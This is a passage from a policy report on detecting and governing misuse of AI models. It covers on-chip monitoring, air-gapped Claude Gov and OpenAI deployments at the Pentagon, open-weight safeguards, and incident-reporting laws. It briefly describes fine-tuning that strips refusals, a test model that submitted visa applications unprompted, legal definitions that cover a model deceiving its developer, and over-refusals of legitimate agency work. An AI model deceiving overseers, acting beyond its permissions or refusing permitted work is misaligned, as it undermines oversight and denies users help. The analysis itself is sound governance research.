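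How much the mechanism intrudes on privacy depends on what it measures. A counter that records only how much a chip has computed is no more intrusive than an electricity meter. But it has the same limitation as accounting for chip-hours, because a small unexplained remainder could contain thousands of forbidden answers. To recognise misuse, the chip would have to examine the content it was processing or refuse to run any software that lacked an approved detector.

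### The dispute over monitoring in the chip

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) considers a chip that checks its own computations for malicious use. Ball concedes that this would have an important advantage, since developers of open-weight models cannot monitor their users and would no longer need to. But Ball argues that the mechanism would be at least "a government-mandated security vulnerability in all frontier AI computing hardware", and at worst a back door that could let the government watch everything those chips did.

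Ball cites as a precedent the Chinese infiltration of American telephone networks that came to light in 2024. The intruders got in at least partly through access that US law had required for police wiretaps. Ball also expects that monitored chips would push some users into an underground market and give rival countries another reason to build their own chips.

Gomes favours governing AI through hardware but shares some of these fears. *The Open-Weight Paradox* warns that governments could use such controls to watch legitimate research, hold back commercial competitors or deny computing to political opponents, and it treats such function creep as likely. Three of the safeguards Gomes proposes would also suit a misuse detector: joint approval by several independent parties, a tamper-evident log and an expiry date. Gomes would also give civil-society groups formal seats in the oversight body,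 access to the logs and the right to challenge decisions.

The FlexHEG processor could also protect privacy by reporting only a conclusion, such as that a training run stayed below a certain amount of computing, without revealing the model or the data. Its designers would publish the design so that outsiders could look for flaws.

These safeguards would make it harder for one government to abuse the system. They do less to address Ball's point about security, because an intruder who exploits a flaw in the processor doesn't need anyone's signature. Publishing the design helps, but the wiretap case suggests that any access built for the authorities will attract capable attackers.

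Ansari also argues that the hardware is secure enough if breaking it costs more than complying, or leaves traces that inspectors can find later, as in the monitoring of nuclear material. Even a state would struggle to open and alter thousands of chips one by one. This is a good argument for a treaty on large training runs, which need thousands of chips, but it is much less reassuring about misuse, where an offender may need to break only a few.

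Ball's objection is strongest against a chip that reads what it processes, but Gomes would start with rules that don't involve reading prompts. The first rules in *The Open-Weight Paradox* would require signed records of large training runs, tie the most capable models to registered installations, and make chips check in periodically. The rule on registered installations could expose the hospital's second server if its copy of the model was capable enough to be covered, but it would not reveal what anyone had asked that copy.

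## Air-gapped and open-weight models

Nearly every check described so far needs something to leave the deployer's machines, whether a log, a certificate or a cloud company's bill. A classified military network may send nothing back to the AI developer, and a computer running downloaded model weights sends nothing back either. The developer knows who its military customer is because the military signed a contract, but the developer of an open-weight model may never find out who uses it.

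### Claude on classified networks

Most of what the public knows about closed models on classified networks comes from a legal dispute. Anthropic makes Claude Gov models for US national security agencies, and in 2026 it fought the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, over limits on their use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks.

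Anthropic supplies a finished model to the department or a defence contractor, and the model runs on a partner company's platform. Cloud providers and the department test each new model before it is used in operations, and Anthropic does not perform or supervise the tests. From then on, Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Both sides accepted these facts, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

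Claude Gov has a much weaker detector than the commercial version of Claude. The detector runs locally and records a risk score for prompts, but it cannot block an answer. Anthropic cannot read the scores. If someone in the government reads them, the scores could help catch an employee who is abusing the system.

Refusals still work without a connection because Anthropic trains them into the weights. Before handing over a model, the developer therefore has to decide what it will refuse. Refusals can also interfere with legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem. Anthropic trains Claude Gov to handle classified material that the ordinary model might refuse, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026).

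To correct Claude, Anthropic has to train a replacement model rather than send a small fix, and the department decides whether to install it. This gives Anthropic some leverage, because closed models improve every few months and a customer that wants the best one will need the next release. But the old model keeps working. When the department ordered its staff to stop using Claude, it allowed up to six months for the change, and Anthropic offered to keep supplying models and engineers in the meantime.

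### Discovering a breach without a signal

Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than its commercial one. It permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court described the policy as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Anthropic could learn of a breach only from someone else, such as the department, a contractor, a whistleblower or a journalist.

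Two incidents in the court record show how fragile this is. According to Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, Anthropic's leaders suggested in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company for permission whenever it wanted an exception to one of the bans. Anthropic would then have relied on the department to call. In the other incident, an Anthropic executive commented to a software contractor on Claude's use in a military operation. Michael took the comment as a challenge to the operation and cited it in a memorandum as a sign of hostility, even though Amodei had told the department that Anthropic had no objection. Other AI companies may now hesitate to ask a contractor how the military uses their models.

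By then the two sides had been arguing for months. In autumn 2025 the department demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude, and the company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not the two bans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. Michael argued in his memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.

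Anthropic replied that it had no access to the deployed model. The company had a motive to play down its access, but the government, which controlled the systems and had strong reason to produce evidence of a back door, produced none. The statement was also awkward for Anthropic, because without the ability to shut off the model, it could not enforce its own bans.

The California court ruled mostly in Anthropic's favour on 27 August. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the ban on military contracts in its review of a separate designation under a different law, Defense News reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). One judge dissented, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

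The department also complained that it could not see inside the model, and defended the designation by citing the opacity of AI development and the breakdown in trust (Whitford, 2026, *US says model opacity, trust breakdown behind Anthropic risk designation*). At the hearing in Washington, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The department can test Claude with prompts that imitate real work, but this shows only how the model responds to those prompts. An air gap therefore prevents the developer from checking how the customer uses the model, without helping the customer check how the developer trained it.

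### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified networks on the day Trump announced the ban. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the terms and quotes parts of the contract. The department may use the models for "all lawful purposes", but not to direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Wording added on 2 March rules out deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement.

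The models run only in the cloud, and OpenAI operates and updates the classifiers. OpenAI engineers with security clearance help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". OpenAI claimed this would let it verify for itself that nobody had crossed its red lines. OpenAI could end the contract if the department broke it.

| Question | Claude Gov, before the ban | OpenAI's agreement, as OpenAI described it |
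|---|---|---|
| Where does the model run? | On partner companies' platforms | In the cloud only |
| Who operates the safeguards? | Not Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What can a detector do? | Record risk scores that Anthropic cannot read | Help OpenAI verify that its red lines hold |
| What are the limits on use? | No mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | All lawful purposes, with limits on surveillance, weapons and high-stakes decisions |
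| How might a breach come to light? | Through the customer, a contractor, a whistleblower or the press | Also through classifiers and cleared staff |

In principle, OpenAI can check far more than Anthropic could, but it did not explain in its announcement who receives an alert or what happens next. A researcher with security clearance who saw a violation might not be allowed to describe it to an executive without clearance, even if that executive had to decide whether to end a contract with the US military.

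A classifier would also struggle to judge whether a use was lawful. If an analyst asks the model to match phone numbers with names, the prompt may look the same whether the people are foreign suspects or Americans, and it may not show the analyst's legal authority. Anthropic wanted to ban certain uses even if they were legal. OpenAI's terms would permit surveillance or weapons that fall within existing law and Pentagon policy, as Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* pointed out.

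OpenAI argued that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the cloud-only rule excludes. The rule is a sensible barrier for a drone that must keep working when it loses its connection, but it does not stop a model in the cloud from helping people choose targets beforehand. OpenAI also said that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood in February, so later changes would not loosen the limits. In the published wording, however, only the directive on autonomous weapons is dated. The clause on human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without giving a date.

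Outsiders have had trouble establishing even what OpenAI agreed to. In September, The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) revealed a contract document with a request for "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said that the document was an early draft and that the company had rejected the phrase. But The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and the government had not marked any of the released documents as drafts. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version but retracted this hours later, according to 凤凰网's *美国防部被曝要求OpenAI提供特别版AI，对军事指令“拒绝率最低”* (2026). A Pentagon spokesman then denied that the phrase was in any current contract, which left open whether an earlier one had contained it.

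A lawsuit produced more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, on the Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the documents show the companies' engineers working closely with the military. Engineers on site may notice misuse that wouldn't appear in any logs sent outside the building. But their job is to make the system useful to the customer, and reporting a problem could cost their employer a contract worth up to $200 million.

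A developer has more leverage over a bank or power company that wants an air-gapped copy. It could require the customer to run a local detector that sends alerts to the customer's own security team, and to admit an inspector before receiving the next model. The inspector could read the alerts on site and take away only the number in each category. A bank worried about its own staff might welcome this, but the arrangement wouldn't stop a dishonest customer from running an unmonitored copy elsewhere.

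### Why a detector is optional with open weights

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model's weights can run them on their own, and free programs for running them are easy to find. A developer can include a detector in the download, but the weights work without it, so anyone who doesn't want monitoring can leave it out.

Detectors for open models are still useful to deployers that want them. A hospital that runs an open model can put Llama Guard or gpt-oss-safeguard in front of it to catch a dishonest employee who cannot change the server. The model's developer learns nothing about what the detector catches, and the hospital can turn it off at any time.

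Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, examined which safeguards still work after a model's release. They wrote the framework for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. In their view, a developer must do most of its safety work before it publishes the weights, and hosting platforms and other organisations must do much of the rest.

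### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Teaching a model an ability it never learned is harder than removing a rule against using it. Tse and colleagues cite recent studies in which developers filtered dangerous material out of the training data from the start. The resulting models resisted harmful retraining much better than models that received safeguards afterwards, and performed just as well on unrelated tasks.

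Filtering training data has limits, because a user can give the model the missing information in a document or let it search for more. Researchers also do not yet know which training texts produce which abilities, so developers cannot be sure what to remove.

The Chinese company Moonshot filtered cyberattack material out of the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October 2026. The filtering lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, The Next Web reported. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so filtering cancelled about a sixth of the improvement.

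The result probably reflects how much hacking has in common with ordinary programming. A model that can find and fix software bugs has learned much of what it needs to exploit them, even if its training data included no guides to cyberattacks. Filtering may work better against biological weapons, where an attacker depends more on specialised facts. The scores also do not measure how easily someone could restore the missing skill by training the published model on the material Moonshot removed. Still, Moonshot accepted a lower score to make its model safer, and some of the lost ability would have helped people who defend computer systems.

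### How durable safeguards in the weights are

Developers of open models also train them to refuse dangerous requests. In a hosted service, detectors can catch what the model fails to refuse. Once the weights are public, refusals may be the only safeguard left, and Tse and colleagues report that a small amount of further training often removes them. Methods for erasing dangerous knowledge from a trained model have often only hidden it.

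Researchers are working on training methods that would make removing a model's safeguards almost as expensive as retraining the whole model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Tse and colleagues cite, describes these methods as promising but hard to make robust. Tests of these safeguards can also make them look more durable than they are.

Users can weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to. If a hospital retrains an open model on its own harmless records, the model may start answering requests it used to refuse, and the hospital will not notice unless it tests for this.

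The size of the best open models gives some protection. Retraining or running them takes expensive hardware and expert staff, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk to come mainly from well-resourced groups. But only one group has to do the difficult work of removing the safeguards. If it publishes the modified model, anyone with enough computing power can run it.

Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to test both the version they plan to release and the most dangerous version a capable attacker could make from its weights. They would also treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because the developer cannot add controls later. They sort releases into three zones: green for models that can be released in full, yellow for those that need a restricted or gradual release, and red for those the developer should hold back.

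The framework's example of a gradual release is Z.AI's own GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI offered wider access through an API, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.AI helped write the framework, so it is not a neutral judge of its own release, but the method is sound. While a model is available only through an API, the developer can monitor it like any closed model and see what people try to do with it. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights became public on 4 November, 12 days after its release. That is long enough to spot clumsy misuse, but a patient attacker would wait for the weights.

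### Licences and hosting platforms

A developer can publish its model under a licence that forbids cyberattacks or requires users to run a detector. Like Anthropic's usage policy at the Pentagon, the licence is a contractual limit that the developer cannot enforce technically. It may influence a company with a legal department and a reputation to protect, but a criminal can ignore it. The developer could sue only after discovering the breach and identifying the culprit.

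Hosting platforms that distribute model weights, such as Hugging Face, have more control. They can remove versions whose publishers advertise that they removed the safeguards, or require people to identify themselves before downloading the most capable models. Earlier copies will survive, but fewer casual users will use a dangerous version if it is hard to find.

Other companies run open-weight models on their own computers and sell access. Many customers use these hosts because the largest models need more hardware than most offices have. Models used this way can still be monitored, because the host receives each prompt and can run a detector, keep logs and close accounts, just as a closed model's developer can. But several hosts may offer the same model, so an offender whose account is closed can move to a host with weaker checks and get the same abilities. A closed model's developer can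 at least set conditions for every company that offers the model, as Anthropic did with its retention rule.

### Noticing the harm instead

When nobody sees the prompts, investigators have to start from the damage. A company discovers an intruder, a bank notices a wave of convincing fraudulent emails, or a security firm finds new malware. This evidence can reveal an attack without exposing anyone's private conversations, but it usually comes late and may not show that the attacker used AI, let alone which model.

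Developers have tried to make their models' output traceable by adding hidden patterns called watermarks. A hosting provider can watermark every answer, but a person running the weights on their own computer can skip that step. Retraining can also remove a watermark built into the model itself.

Tse and colleagues suggest several indirect ways to learn how open models are misused. Developers of closed models can describe the misuse they see, since people probably try similar things with open models. Researchers can examine modified versions posted on public platforms, and companies can warn one another about incidents. These methods can show that a kind of misuse is spreading, but they will rarely identify the person responsible.

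Weaknesses in open-weight models are also harder to fix. If researchers find a dangerous weakness in a hosted model, the provider can fix it for every customer at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone install it, and an attacker would prefer the old one.

### Whether strict monitoring drives people to open models

Some people argue that strict monitoring of closed models will reduce monitoring overall, because users who dislike it will switch to open models, where no developer can see them. This argument is not equally strong for honest customers and criminals.

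Some honest customers leave over monitoring, as their reaction to Anthropic's retention rule showed, but they do not necessarily choose open models. After its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon tested closed models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions and found other suppliers of closed models willing to negotiate.

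Many businesses that do choose open models have other reasons. Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor are among the American firms using Chinese open-weight models, according to a November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), The Record's article on the report, attributed the trend to the models' low prices, good performance and ease of adaptation. On this evidence, looser monitoring would bring few of these companies back, because the open models would still be cheaper.

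Criminals have a stronger motive to escape monitoring, and Goemans and colleagues expect some of them to turn to open models. But many people still break the rules on closed models, as the number of accounts Anthropic bans shows. Some may not know how to run an open model, while others may want the abilities of the best closed one.

A simple calculation shows how much displacement it would take for stricter monitoring to backfire. Suppose 1,000 people misuse a closed model and the provider catches 60 per cent of them. Stricter monitoring would catch 80 per cent of those who stay, but some will leave for open models, where nobody catches them. The provider will still catch more people in total as long as:

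share who leave < 1 − (old detection rate ÷ new detection rate)

Here the limit is 1 − (0.6 ÷ 0.8), or 25 per cent. If 200 people left, the provider would catch 640 of the remaining 800, compared with 600 before. If 300 left, it would catch 560. Nobody has published the numbers needed to do this calculation for a real provider.

The formula also treats all offenders alike. The most careful ones are probably the most likely to leave, and the provider might not have caught them anyway. They may also be the most dangerous, so the total could understate how much a few departures matter.

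An offender who switches also has to accept a weaker model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index on 3 December, but that the best closed models were still some months ahead. The hardest attacks depend on abilities that appear first in closed models. Grogan (2026) argued in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that open models had already reached frontier performance, and for routine office work that may be close to the truth.

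The gap between closed and open models gives defenders time. While only closed models can find a kind of software flaw, their developers can watch for people exploiting it, and software companies can use the same models to find and repair the flaws first. Once an open model catches up, monitoring the closed ones no longer keeps that ability from attackers. The jump from 33 to 81 per cent between two Kimi models suggests that this time can be short. Monitoring is therefore most valuable on the newest models, and a provider that wants to limit displacement could relax it on older ones that open models have overtaken.

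### The case for openness

Running an open model locally is more private than using any hosted service. A doctor can use one on patients' records, and a journalist can use one to search leaked documents, without sending the files to anyone else. Neither has to trust a provider's promise about data retention or worry that someone will secretly change a detector to look for something new. In countries where the government might order AI companies to report dissidents, this privacy could matter more than any misuse a detector would catch.

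Open models also make their users less dependent on a supplier. Amazon Bedrock's customers lost Fable 5 to an export control directive in June, which cannot happen to someone who has downloaded an open model. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government against Anthropic, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier's power to withhold or alter an important technology creates a risk even if the supplier means no harm. Grogan concludes that a government gains more control by holding the weights itself. The same reasoning applies to a hospital in a country that fears American sanctions, though a hospital may find it harder to pay for the hardware.

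Open weights also let outsiders check a developer's claims. Researchers can study a model's internal workings, look for biases and measure how easily its safeguards can be removed. They can't do any of this properly through an API. Security teams can adapt an open model and run it on their own machines while they respond to an attack. Most developers keep their training data private, so outsiders can't learn everything from the weights, but they can usually learn more about the safeguards in an open model than about the secret detectors around a closed one.

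Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that these benefits may outweigh the added risk of releasing weights. Whether they do depends on the model. One that is far behind the frontier gives criminals little that they cannot already get elsewhere, so the case for publishing it is strong. The case is weaker for a model that would be the first to make a dangerous ability available to everyone. Developers also need to consider releases together, because small increases in risk can add up to a large one, and nobody can withdraw the earlier models once people have copied them.

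## Legal duties to log and report misuse

When a model runs on a private computer or behind an air gap, its developer has no technical means of seeing misuse. A government could still order somebody to look for it, keep records or report it. These are separate duties, and they fall on different people:

| Duty | Who is able to carry it out | An existing example |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor use for signs of misuse | Whoever runs the detector | US banks, for money laundering |
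| Keep logs | Whoever has the prompts and outputs | Deployers of high-risk AI in the EU, from December 2027 |
| Report misuse | Whoever learns of it | US online services, for child abuse images |
| Open records on demand | Whoever possesses or controls them | Anyone who receives a valid subpoena |

If Anthropic stores a customer's conversations, runs the detector and receives the alerts, a single order to Anthropic covers all of these duties. If the customer holds the logs, the duties are split between the two companies. A law that requires only the developer to report misuse then applies to a company whose staff cannot read the conversations, while the customer, who can read them, may lawfully report nothing.

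### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use, and the most powerful general-purpose models regardless of use. High-risk uses include hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. A bank that scores loan applications with AI will have to monitor the system as its instructions describe, and keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. It must also tell the system's developer and the authorities about any serious incident. The developer is the company that built the loan-scoring product, which may not be the company that trained the model inside it. The developer generally has 15 days to report the incident to a national regulator, and less if somebody has died.

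This chain of reports works even if the developer sees no prompts, because the deployer sees them and reports any incident. It therefore works equally well for a model on the bank's own server. But the duties apply to loan scoring, so they do not cover a programmer at the bank who uses the same model to write malware. A serious incident must also involve actual harm, such as a death, grave damage to property or a lasting failure of critical infrastructure, so an alert about a foiled attack would not count. And if the bank's managers ordered the misuse, they would have to report themselves.

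None of these duties applies yet. An amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed many of the high-risk duties, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products.

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its developer must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. ComplexDiscovery reported that the amendment did not change the date when the Office's full enforcement role begins, 2 August 2026. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Ansari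 points out that this threshold does not account for what happens after training, so a deployer that gets dangerous results from a smaller model by running it for longer does not cross it.

Open models are exempt from some of the paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. The developer of a very powerful open model therefore has the same duty to report serious incidents as Anthropic or OpenAI. But, as Tse and colleagues note, it cannot see how people use the model, so it has far less to report.

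However, an open licence does not exempt the deployer of a high-risk system. A bank that downloads an open model to score loans will have to keep logs like any other bank. The duty falls on whoever operates the system, which makes it the Act's most useful feature for models on customers' machines. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover Claude on a classified network.

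### California and New York

California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on frontier models that cover incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

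SB 53's definition of a reportable incident covers death or injury resulting from stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, certain cases of a model deceiving its developer, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". A customer's misuse would usually have to qualify as catastrophic-risk harm, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If a criminal used a model to shut down one hospital's computers, the developer would probably have nothing to report under SB 53, even if it had the whole conversation on file.

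New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely but shortens the deadline to 72 hours. Its duties begin on 1 January 2027.

Both deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident, so a developer that never learns of an attack planned on an air-gapped server misses neither the 15-day nor the three-day deadline. California also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. A victim could do so, but may not know that the attacker used AI. How California runs such procedures may matter well beyond the state, as *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argued about its implementation of the law as a whole.

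### Federal demands and pending bills

Congress has not created a general duty to report AI misuse, but the White House has tried to create one by issuing a statement. In October 2026 Anthropic told the State Department that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, 19 of them in August. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, responded that all AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the statement set out no penalties.

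Read literally, the phrase "incidents involving their models" includes a customer's cyberattack, but a company can't immediately disclose an incident that only its customer's security team knows about. The visa applications were easier to disclose because they came from Anthropic's own testing.

Two of the main bills in Congress have the same blind spot:

- **The SAFE AI Act** would require incident reporting from frontier developers, with civil penalties for violations, according to Sara Jacobs's office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The announcement does not define an incident. The bill would also place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before deployment, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, reported. Evaluators in a developer's office would not thereby gain access to a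 customer's logs. Most of the measures would start only after 18 months.
- **The MONITOR Act**, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Its power therefore lies mainly before release. For open weights that is the right moment, since no regulator can recall them later, and for hosted models a regulator might make approval depend on how the developer plans to monitor customers.

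Hashim and colleagues judge SAFE the strongest of three serious bills. The third, the FRONTIER Act, defined a critical safety incident in July in terms that resembled California's. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Representative Lori Trahan's office, lists unauthorised access to weights, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, loss of control, and deception of the developer. Under that wording, a customer's preparations for an attack would not count as an incident until the catastrophe had happened. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, welcomed the bill's 72-hour deadline, down from 15 days in an earlier draft. Trahan has since revised the bill. PYMNTS reported that a narrower proposal, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would give companies seven days after discovering certain dangerous incidents to notify the Commerce Department.

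Shorter deadlines help only when the developer has the evidence and is slow to share it, as Anthropic was with the false murder tip in Philadelphia. To get evidence the developer never had, a legislature would have to put a duty on deployers as well, which neither California's law nor the American bills appear to do.

### Why US law requires reports of abuse images but no search

US law on child sexual abuse material distinguishes searching from reporting more sharply than any AI law does. Section 2258A of the federal criminal code requires an online service that learns of apparent abuse images to report them to NCMEC, the US centre that collects such reports, and to preserve what it reported, currently for a year. The section does not require the service to search for such images.

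The reason is largely constitutional. The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches by the government, but not from searches a private company chooses to make. If Google scans its users' files for its own reasons and finds a crime, the police can use the result. If a statute ordered Google to scan, a court could treat Google as the government's agent. Google would then be searching millions of people without a warrant or any suspicion, and a judge might exclude the evidence from trial, which could let some offenders go free.

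Defendants have argued that the reporting duty already turns companies into government agents. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025), a comparison of regulatory models for AI misuse, explains that appeals courts have rejected this argument. In *United States v. Rosenow*, the Ninth Circuit held that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching", because companies remain free not to search.

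The Fourth Amendment can apply to a private company's search even if the government did not order it. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered drug tests that federal rules allowed private railways to carry out but did not require. The court held that the Fourth Amendment applied because the government had removed legal obstacles to the tests and made plain that it wanted them and their results. The court still upheld the tests as reasonable, given the danger of an impaired train crew.

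An AI law could raise both of the legal questions in that case. If a regulator approved only models whose developers scanned every customer's prompts, a defendant could argue that the scanning was a government search. Prosecutors could answer that looking for biological weapons is at least as reasonable as testing train drivers. A search for petty fraud would be much harder to defend. It's uncertain how courts would rule, but the risk is a good reason to keep any compulsory search narrow.

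Private monitoring under a contract avoids most of this difficulty. A bank that turns on Enterprise Frontier Safeguards has agreed to the scan, and no official ordered it.

### The exception to zero data retention

OpenAI cites this law as its reason for keeping images flagged as possible child abuse material, even when they come from ZDR customers. OpenAI scans by choice, but once it finds an apparent abuse image, it has to report the image and can no longer delete everything.

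Human review catches mistakes, but it also has a legal purpose. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit ruled that police needed a warrant to open images that Google's software had matched to known abuse material, because no Google employee had looked at those files. Other appeals courts have been more willing to accept a software match alone. If a company has a person check each image before reporting it, police can use the report more easily in any circuit.

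For other kinds of misuse, by contrast, Private Safety Processing lets no OpenAI employee read the conversation, and the company learns only the alert's category and severity. If OpenAI told the police that an account had triggered a severe cyberattack alert, the police would have no text to read and would need to ask the customer for it. They might also struggle to justify a warrant, given how many alerts are false.

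The exception for images would be hard to extend to cyberattacks. Possessing an abuse image is usually a crime in itself, and the law names one organisation to receive the reports, but a question about a software flaw is normally innocent. A rule that made OpenAI keep and read every conversation flagged for hacking would expose a lot of legitimate security work.

### Does a duty to report discourage looking?

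De Mello Barreto sees a clear benefit in a duty to report AI misuse. Someone banned by one developer can move to another company's model, and a central office could warn other developers. US privacy law already lets AI providers share some information with the authorities, for example in an emergency that threatens someone's life, but does not clearly require them to. California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that included a reporting rule with a 72-hour deadline, but the governor vetoed it.

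A duty to report misuse may discourage companies from detecting it. De Mello Barreto compares Facebook's public feeds, where Meta detects and reports abuse images, with WhatsApp, where end-to-end encryption prevents Meta from seeing them. AI companies could similarly limit what they see by moving models onto users' devices or adopting homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it.

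The history of abuse-image reporting only partly supports this worry. Many American platforms search for these images although no law requires them to, and they make millions of reports a year. One reason they search is that abuse images damage the platform that hosts them. A developer has a similar motive to stop attacks made with its model, but its business customers may value confidentiality more than stopping those attacks. Anthropic and OpenAI moved logs out of their control in 2026 because customers demanded it. Nothing suggests that they did so to escape reporting, but the effect on what they can report is the same as if they had.

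### Copying the rules for banks

Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and later laws, a US bank must identify its customers, monitor their transactions and keep records. A bank that detects suspicious activity generally has 30 days to report it to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. The law protects the bank from being sued over the report and forbids it to tell the customer. Government examiners check whether the monitoring works.

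Several of these rules would suit AI. A deployer might report an employee more readily if the employee could not sue over the report. A central agency could link alerts about an attack spread over several companies' accounts. Examiners could test deployers' detectors with planted attacks.

The ban on warning the customer would be harder to copy, because both Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems send alerts to the customer, even if the customer is the offender. A workable rule might let the customer's security team handle alerts about employees and outsiders, and have the provider report any suspicion about the customer itself to the agency. However, the provider would need more information than a category to form such a suspicion.

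Banks also investigate alerts before they file reports. If an agency received every raw alert, most would be false, so someone has to read the conversation first. When the customer holds the logs, only the customer's staff can do this, and their incentives to conceal misuse were the original problem.

A more basic difference is that a bank's payments change balances in its accounts, so examiners can check its monitoring against them. TD Bank still left 92 per cent of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, outside its automatic monitoring for more than six years, and pleaded guilty in the United States in 2024. But its accounts made it possible to work out how much it had missed. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own server has no comparable accounts, because the server can answer a prompt without recording it.

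Bank-style duties would also cover far more businesses if they applied to every user of AI. The United States has a few thousand banks, all licensed, whereas almost any company may run an AI model. It would be unreasonable to make a furniture shop set up a compliance department because its staff use a chatbot. The duties would make more sense for companies that serve models to many others, such as cloud providers and commercial hosts of open-weight models. Ansari describes proposals to use cloud companies as record-keepers, but warns that these were designed around large, identifiable customers with long training runs. Everyday AI use consists of very many small requests, many of them sent by software, so a cloud company would find it harder to identify who is behind each one.

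### Required records and the Fourth Amendment

De Mello Barreto proposes considering a rule between reporting alone and full monitoring, under which AI providers would keep certain records and the government would need legal process to see them. The Supreme Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act's record-keeping requirements in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). According to de Mello Barreto, it mattered that the Act gave the government no direct access to the records and covered specific kinds of transaction, and that the records had a clear link to law enforcement.

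Two years later, in *United States v. Miller*, the court decided that customers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in records held by their bank. AI conversations may get more protection. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the court extended Fourth Amendment protection to mobile phone location records, even though the phone company held them. Lower courts have since considered how revealing the data is, how much of a person's life it covers, and whether its collection is automatic and hard to avoid.

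De Mello Barreto finds that all three questions raise concerns about AI. Prompts can directly expose intimate thoughts, and a great many people write them. The third point was the weakest in March 2025, because people chose to type each question, but it has become stronger as employers have built AI into ordinary work. Business prompts about insurance claims are less intimate than conversations with a chatbot companion. A rule limited to business customers should therefore have a better chance in court, although employees also ask AI about their health and their managers.

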